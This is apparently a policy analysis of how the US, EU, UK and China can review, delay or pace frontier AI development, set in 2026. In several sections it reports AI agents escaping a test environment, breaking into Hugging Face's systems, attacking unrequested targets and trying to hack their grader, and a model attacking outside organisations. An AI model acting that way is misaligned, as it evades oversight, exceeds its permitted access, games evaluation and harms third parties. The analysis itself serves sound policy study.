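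According to Axios, the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days, and this rule might matter more. Axios' account doesn't make clear whether the rule applies to the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting the government's employees would only protect the developer's secrets. But if the rule covers the developer's own staff, researchers could lose their best tool for a month each time, and the review would slow development directly.

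### David Sacks and the case for waiting

David Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but he objected after the White House asked OpenAI to wait. He wrote that a year earlier Trump had called for winning the AI race by being "pro-innovation," and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios described a wider split among Trump's technology allies over whether security worries should outweigh the need to stay ahead of China.

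The critics wanted different things. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, thought competitive pressure had helped drive AI's rapid progress, as developers kept overtaking one another. Reviews might weaken that pressure. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and complained about "a moving target." A published rule with a fixed 30-day wait might satisfy Pincus, but it would not address Sacks's objection.

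The delay looks too short to support Sacks's warning. Epoch AI estimates the average American lead over China at about seven months, so 13 days is roughly 6 percent of it. Even if every American release came 30 days late, the lead in released models would shrink by only one month in total, because development would continue during each review. Sacks would have a stronger case if reviews became much longer or began to restrict training.

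There is also little sign that the delays drove customers to Chinese models. Use of Chinese open models had surged by late June, but Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that the main reasons were low prices and the freedom to adapt the models. He thought unpredictable American policy had added to the surge.

The best argument for waiting is that a model good at finding software flaws helps whoever uses it first. If banks, hospitals and software companies get it a few weeks early, they can repair some of the flaws before criminals have the same tool. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to check newly found flaws and coordinate the repairs. Rosen and O'Brien likewise emphasize wider access to AI tools for defense in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. The benefit depends on choosing the right partners and giving them enough time, and 13 days is short for an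 organization that has to test a repair before installing it.

This argument is also weaker if attackers already have models that are as good. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model does little to limit attackers and may leave most defenders with worse tools.

A review of nearly finished models before release would come too late to prevent accidents during earlier internal tests. In July 2026, during one such test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, the agents escaped onto the open internet from an environment that was supposed to contain them.

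## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the US government's answer

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to slow down and asked governments to help. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft expressed support. President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax, and on September 29 he signed a voluntary accord with six companies that does not limit how fast they improve their models. This is the most direct test of the government's willingness to pace AI development, because some of the companies it would have restrained were asking for help.

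### The employees' statement

In July, staff at the leading AI companies had already warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to pace automated AI development. By July 28, 1,134 people had signed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and 37 more had joined by the next day. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

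The statement's signatories wanted the option of slowing AI development later, which they thought nobody yet had the means to do. A CNN report, carried by ABC7 Los Angeles as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates their request by describing the statement as urging the government to slow AI development.

They also explained that companies don't slow down on their own because competitors would overtake them. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

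The statement doesn't list the missing tools, but a government would at least need to measure AI progress and check that nobody was cheating. Counting the compute used in training would no longer be enough if AI systems were finding better training methods by themselves.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei came late to supporting a slowdown. Earlier in 2026 he had called even a substantial one untenable, because authoritarian states would continue AI development without the democracies. In June he asked for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), goes further by addressing how fast companies develop models as well as whether finished models are safe.

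Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The other is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He notes that other companies, including his own, have had similar but less severe incidents.

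Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behavior that now worries him. Today's models can be studied for that behavior, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

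Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer would give an outside team, such as the research group METR, continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its models and how it trains them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other frontier developers.

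Next, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress." He writes that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Finally, he wants the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify the other side's compliance.

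OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI agreed too. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Altman also said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that the company had discussed pausing some tests.

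None of these endorsements specified how fast the industry should move, which is harder to agree on than the need to slow down. They still carry some weight because Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build many of the models that the United States is counting on to stay ahead of China.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing its own share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties.

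That objection works well against evaluators whom a company has invited in and can presumably ask to leave. It is weaker against Amodei's full plan, because he wanted governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. But a law that guaranteed only access would still not let evaluators stop a dangerous training run.

### How officials and Nvidia replied

Trump answered the next day in Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI, wins," according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He conceded that guardrails were possible but complained about "negative forces" who were warning of things that would not happen. On September 14 he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the danger "a hoax." Huang, whose company sells chips that would be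 less urgent to buy in a slowdown, has also called the risks overblown.

Trump therefore gave two separate reasons, that the United States must win and that the danger isn't real. The second matters more for what the government might do later, because a president who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to want a slowdown on any terms. If he feared the race but thought he had to win it, he might accept a slowdown that China also accepted.

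House Speaker Mike Johnson argued only from competition with China. He told CNN that there should be no moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." He preferred to let the companies lead on safety. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium and still wanted the United States to keep its lead. But Johnson's worry is close to Amodei's own argument from earlier in the year, and if China keeps going, it applies to a slowdown as well as to a halt.

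At the White House on September 29, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead." He supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He also accused them of mixed motives, since they could face enormous product liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He said Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use rules to hold back newer ones.

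Sacks is right that a company such as Anthropic is legally free to slow down by itself, but this would do little to slow the race. If one of several evenly matched developers halved its rate of progress for a year, it would finish the year six months behind its rivals. The best model in the world would be about as good as if nobody had slowed down, and the developer would lose customers without making the public much safer.

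A company worries about being sued over a catastrophic cyberattack only if it thinks one is reasonably likely. So even if Altman and Amodei were acting purely out of self-interest, their fear of being sued would be evidence that the danger is real.

Officials also disagreed about what regulation would do to the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Sacks thought the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Regulation is unlikely to both ruin and entrench those companies, and its effect would depend on how Congress wrote it.

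Sacks's own position also contains some tension. In June he warned that holding back GPT-5.6 put the American lead at risk, though the delay lasted only 13 days. If slowing down is so dangerous, it should not matter much whether officials or executives decide to do it. Sacks could answer that companies know their own models best and would slow down only when they had to, but that requires more trust in their judgment than he showed when he questioned their motives.

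### Are the existing tools enough?

Trump also said the United States already has the tools to keep AI safe. On Truth Social, his social media site, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president."

He has a point about finished models. In June his administration forced two of them offline within hours and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Garekar calls this proof that the White House has a "kill switch," although it had to rely on export law because no law deals specifically with AI safety.

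That switch controls release, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. The powers that might slow development, such as rationing chips or attaching conditions to federal contracts, have not been tested for that purpose. The employees who signed the July statement thought there were no tools for pacing development, while Trump thought the government had the tools it needed for safety. Both could be partly right, because officials can stop a particular product but have no tested way to slow a whole industry and confirm that it has slowed.

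The government's powers can slow AI development only if officials are willing to use them. Officials acted against Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's chief executive told them about a specific weakness in its safeguards. Three months later, several of the industry's leaders warned of much greater harm, and Trump answered that it would not happen. He has not said what evidence would change his mind. A safeguard that depends on the president's judgment can also change with each election.

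### Why rivals may be afraid to agree

Companies may need the government's permission to coordinate a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Nobody knows which approach courts would take to a pact to limit training or postpone new models.

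Safety would be an uncertain antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying the race is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

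Antitrust law can also apply to agreements about research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls for cars. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies would be slowing down for a better reason, but a prosecutor would see a similar arrangement, in which rivals promise not to outdo each other in research.

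Under antitrust law, a company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses. Criminal charges over a safety agreement made in public seem unlikely, because prosecutors usually reserve them for secret cartels. A civil suit is more plausible. Customers could claim that the agreement left them paying for older models, and an administration that regards advocates of a slowdown as "negative forces" could also sue.

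Some parts of Amodei's plan carry more legal risk than others. A company can admit evaluators without consulting anyone. Competitors in many industries set safety standards together, and courts usually allow this unless the standards are a way to exclude rivals. An agreed limit on the rate of progress would carry the most risk, but it would also do the most to slow the race.

Stanciuc reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. The government could grant something like that in several ways:

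| Form of protection | Who would grant it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department | Tell the companies whether the department currently intends to sue; others still could |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president or an official acting for him, with the attorney general's approval | Give the companies a legal defense for what they do under the agreement |
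| Special exemption | Congress | Protect whatever conduct the law describes |

Section 708, which LawAI had suggested using to pace training runs, is the most relevant because it needs no new vote in Congress. In August 2020, during Trump's first term, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competing companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment in the coronavirus pandemic.

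The procedure might be awkward for Trump because he would in effect have to treat as real a danger that he has called a hoax. To begin it, the president or his delegate has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The attorney general then has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Trump is not known to have started the process.

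Even if he did, a waiver would have limits. It would allow companies to slow down together but not require them to, so one ambitious company could undermine the agreement by refusing to join. It also would not bind Chinese developers or foreign competition authorities. Still, it would cost the government almost nothing and leave the pace to the companies, as Sacks says he wants. It would therefore address most objections to heavy-handed regulation, though not the one about China.

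### The order and the accord of September 29

The White House responded on September 29 with two documents. The first is an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," or "SI," in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It also gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order does not restrict AI development or release.

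The new name could still cause trouble for lawmakers. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and some members of Congress want to ban such systems. A law that didn't define the term carefully might now seem to cover a customer service chatbot. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already used the new term in the title of its November announcement about rented chips.

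The second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a page of text followed by a page of signatures. Trump signed it along with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

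1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into computer systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls.
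4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility that the measures will eventually become law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

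Unlike the government's review of models before release, the accord covers training, the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in occurred. A company that took the accord seriously might have to delay a training run while it fixed a problem. But the accord sets no maximum rate of progress and no test that a model must pass before training continues. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's own directors decide what to do.

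The government has tried voluntary pledges before. In July 2023 seven companies, including four of the six that signed Trump's accord, promised President Biden that they would let outsiders test their models' security before release. The accord is more specific about who should check whom inside a company. Unlike the accord, which has no legal force, Biden's October 2023 executive order created a legal duty to report to the government, but it demanded fewer safety measures than the accord does.

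A news report that day reflected badly on self-policing. While Altman was giving a speech about new products, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is right, OpenAI employees noticed the danger, but nobody could make the executives listen. The board committee in the accord is meant to do that, but whether it can depends on how independent the directors are, since nobody outside the company has to approve their decision.

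The Federal Trade Commission's existing power to act against deceptive business practices might give the accord some force. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while secretly ignoring it might be breaking the law. But the accord mostly describes what companies "should" do, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

The regular meetings bring the companies a little closer to the coordination that Amodei wanted, but antitrust lawyers usually warn competitors against meeting like this. An invitation from the president gives the companies useful political cover, but not the legal defense that section 708 would provide. They will probably discuss safety practices but not how fast each of them should develop AI.

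Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

### What had changed by December

The clearest change is at Anthropic, where embedded evaluators have begun work. Amodei announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and credits the accord with encouraging similar steps across the industry. An outside auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access, so other companies could follow the accord while giving outsiders less access than Anthropic does.

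The new essay outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement," and pacing of the frontier. Full recursive self-improvement usually means AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps toward following the framework voluntarily, and hopes to formalize them. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable.

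The administration did act on one of Amodei's requests. During a visit by China's president in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei praised these steps. A hotline could help the two governments avoid a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow down.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has slowed down since September. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, so there is little to show what would have happened otherwise. The public signs from September were mixed. OpenAI put off its share sale, but on the day its president signed the accord, it announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Anthropic's evaluators may eventually be able to say whether it has slowed down, but Anthropic will have no reliable way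 to know whether its rivals have done the same unless they give outsiders similar access.

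## The powers of the European Union and Britain

European Union law lets officials take a general-purpose AI model off the market if it is dangerous. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce that law on August 2, 2026. By early December it had sent developers many questions but had not restricted any model. Italy's data protection authority is the European regulator that has interrupted AI services, using privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. In 2024 Britain promised a law on the most powerful models, then put it off.

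### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk," meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. Under *Article 51*, officials presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold and change the threshold as training methods improve.

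This threshold is low enough to cover a model like GPT-4, which President Biden's reporting rules would not have applied to. Developers of such models must assess and reduce several kinds of risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control. By contrast, the US review of models before release covers only hacking ability.

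Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are building one of these models. So European officials should hear about some training runs before those runs are complete, although they have no power to approve or refuse them.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and use its formal powers only if the talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The formal powers are these:

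| Provision | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Many requests since August 24 |
| Article 92 | Test a model, with access to its source code if necessary | None |
| Article 93 | Request safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

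The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedures for testing, lets officials demand a model's weights and any access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they looked at. The Commission gets this access only for a particular evaluation, while Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access permanently.

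The strongest power is in *Article 93*, but the European Commission's text of the article describes it as a power to "request" measures. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine, which may not be enough to make it comply. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €40 billion a year and makes a fifth of them in the EU. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, while leaving the EU would cost it €8 billion in sales each year. The developer might prefer to pay the fine, unless it expected the Commission to fine it again.

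The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order a developer to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Such an order would be the closest European equivalent of the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but the developer would have grounds to challenge it. The Commission wrote the regulation under Articles 92 and 101, which let it settle the details of evaluations and fines, and neither article mentions emergency orders.

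### Questions but no orders

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

The Commission became more interested in two of these companies because of incidents during their tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet and attacked three outside organizations. On September 11 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*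 (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

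*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

This is slower than the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but much of the delay comes from safeguards that critics of that order wanted. Before fining a company, the Commission must explain its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or change the fine. Unlike Anthropic in June, a developer facing the Commission would know which rule it had supposedly broken.

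Staffing may also limit what the Commission does. Of the 140 staff in its AI Office, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and others told EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much compute a developer has used.

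### Why Europe has little hold over training

The EU's leverage comes from its market of about 450 million people. Its rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. An American developer that loses access loses a lot of money, but it keeps its customers elsewhere and can start its next training run in Texas without EU approval.

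A developer can work around a European obstacle by releasing its product elsewhere first, as Google did in 2023. It opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. There is no sign that the two-month delay slowed Google's research.

The wording of the AI Act also limits the Commission. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that another provision exempts such work from the Act altogether. Both incidents the Commission is investigating happened during tests, so lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Commission has no authority over them.

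People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the AI Act supports this view, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks from development as well as from use. The Act exempts models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

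The outcome could depend on which models were being tested. If a model was already on sale in Europe, its developer can hardly claim that it was still in pre-market research. The lawyers' reading looks stronger for an unreleased model tested only in the United States. If that reading is right, the Act would do less to restrain development, because developers test their newest and most capable models before selling them.

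The EU can still influence training by setting conditions for sale. For example, a developer has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a strict European condition might change how a company trains its model for everyone. But none of the current conditions limits the size of a training run or how fast models can improve. If the EU added such a limit, a company could skip the European market or enter it late, as Google did.

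European governments also want to use the models. For months they tried to get access to Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier answered that the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access. It is harder for a government to threaten to ban a model that it needs to protect its hospitals and banks.

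### The Digital Omnibus

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the AI Act, it was also trying to loosen parts of it. Much of the argument for loosening it came from a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology and noted that about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. He blamed a shortage of investment, a fragmented market, and complicated, overlapping rules. A year later he urged the EU to pause the AI Act's next stage, which covered high-risk systems, until it better understood the drawbacks.

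High-risk systems are mostly AI products for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Many of the companies that must follow the rules for these systems are European. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations.

The US government was pushing in the same direction. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That September the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion in an advertising case, and President Trump threatened to retaliate with trade measures. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the United States might lower its steel and aluminum tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules.

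The Commission had published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, five days before Lutnick made that offer in Brussels. It said that consultations in 2025 had revealed practical problems with applying the Act. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies and Draghi had asked for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much difference it made.

The original proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready. The EU's governments and Parliament instead set fixed dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The final law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the old deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed duties include giving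 high-risk systems the "stop" button that Perez discusses in his survey of stopping powers.

The omnibus also made some rules stricter. It gave the AI Office a bigger role in enforcement and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Commission was already investigating the social network X over images of this kind made with its AI tool Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. That investigation falls under a separate law on online platforms.

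The omnibus changed little for frontier developers. Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93, and these began on schedule. Europe therefore gave the most relief to companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the softening as partly an attempt to attract AI startups and get access to the best models. Both aims would give the Commission a reason to hesitate before using the powers it kept.

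### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The EU had no law on AI yet, so the Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which lets a national regulator act immediately when people's rights are at risk.

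The Garante had several complaints. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and, in the Garante's view, had no legal basis for using so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI didn't check users' ages. A software fault ten days earlier had also exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

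On April 11 the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, base its training on consent or on a "legitimate interest," and let people object to the use of their data and have false information corrected or deleted. It also had to ask Italian users to confirm their age, and it had until September to introduce a proper age verification system. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks.

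The ban mainly affected Italian users, who adapted quickly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools to get around internet blocks.

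The order could have affected development much more. The Garante was questioning whether OpenAI had any right to train on personal data taken from the internet, and every large language model depends on such data. If it had insisted on consent from each person, OpenAI could not realistically have complied, and regulators in other EU countries might have copied the demand. The Garante let training continue by accepting legitimate interest as a possible legal basis. It did not ask OpenAI to retrain or delete a model.

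In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same practices. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, and planned to appeal. The fine was still far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data the company collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

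OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted its Italian customers back. DeepSeek denied having a business in Italy, so the Garante had much less to bargain with. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its best model ten days before the order, and Italians could still download them or use the model through another company.

Neither order is known to have slowed the training of a new model. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios. The Garante's order against ChatGPT worked fairly well for its purpose of protecting personal data, since OpenAI gave people more control over their data within a month.

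### Britain's postponed AI bill

Britain is outside the EU, so the AI Act covers British developers only when they offer models in the EU. But British law could apply directly to frontier research, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers block or undo a takeover, or the purchase of an asset such as a patent or an algorithm, if it threatens national security. Buyers must notify the government of many deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. In July 2022 ministers used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

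Britain's National Security and Investment Act can keep technology away from a rival, but it is poorly suited to slowing a developer that already owns what it needs. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, long before the act existed, and DeepMind can start a training run without buying anything from a British company.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to go further. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative program, it promised to seek suitable legislation for those "working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models." Ministers wanted to make developers' voluntary promises on safety testing legally binding. Such a law might have covered development as well as release, depending on how Parliament wrote it.

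The government never agreed on a text for the bill. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to avoid a conflict with the Trump administration. By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was talking about a broader bill in a later session, which would also cover the copyright dispute between AI companies and artists, but there was still no bill at the end of the year.

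In the meantime the government relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' permission. The institute has skilled staff and has often had access to models before their public release. But it had no legal right to that access, and it lost access to two models when the US government acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

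## China's control over its own AI companies

China's government can restrain an AI company with fewer legal obstacles than any Western government faces. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and officials can often get a company to comply with a phone call. Officials decide which chatbots the public may use. They have also limited purchases of American chips, made Meta give up a Chinese-founded AI startup, and required some leading AI researchers to ask permission before going abroad. They don't seem to have taken any of these steps to slow the improvement of models, although the chip limits have probably had that effect.

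### How a chatbot gets approved

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet, began registering algorithms in March 2022. The first rules covered systems that recommend content such as videos and news, and gave companies ten working days after launch to register. Rules on "deep synthesis," such as AI-generated video and voices, followed later that year. They require companies to verify users' real names and label synthetic content, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

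The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, seem to repeat the same duty to register. But Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found from interviews with Chinese lawyers that the regulator had added a second, much tougher procedure for products open to the public. It works roughly like this:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
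2. It sends the regulator a security self-assessment, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives provincial officials test accounts, so that they or their contractors can question the model before the public sees it.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. The regulator publishes the successful filing and stays in touch with the company after launch.

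Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement, so the basic arrangement has lasted.

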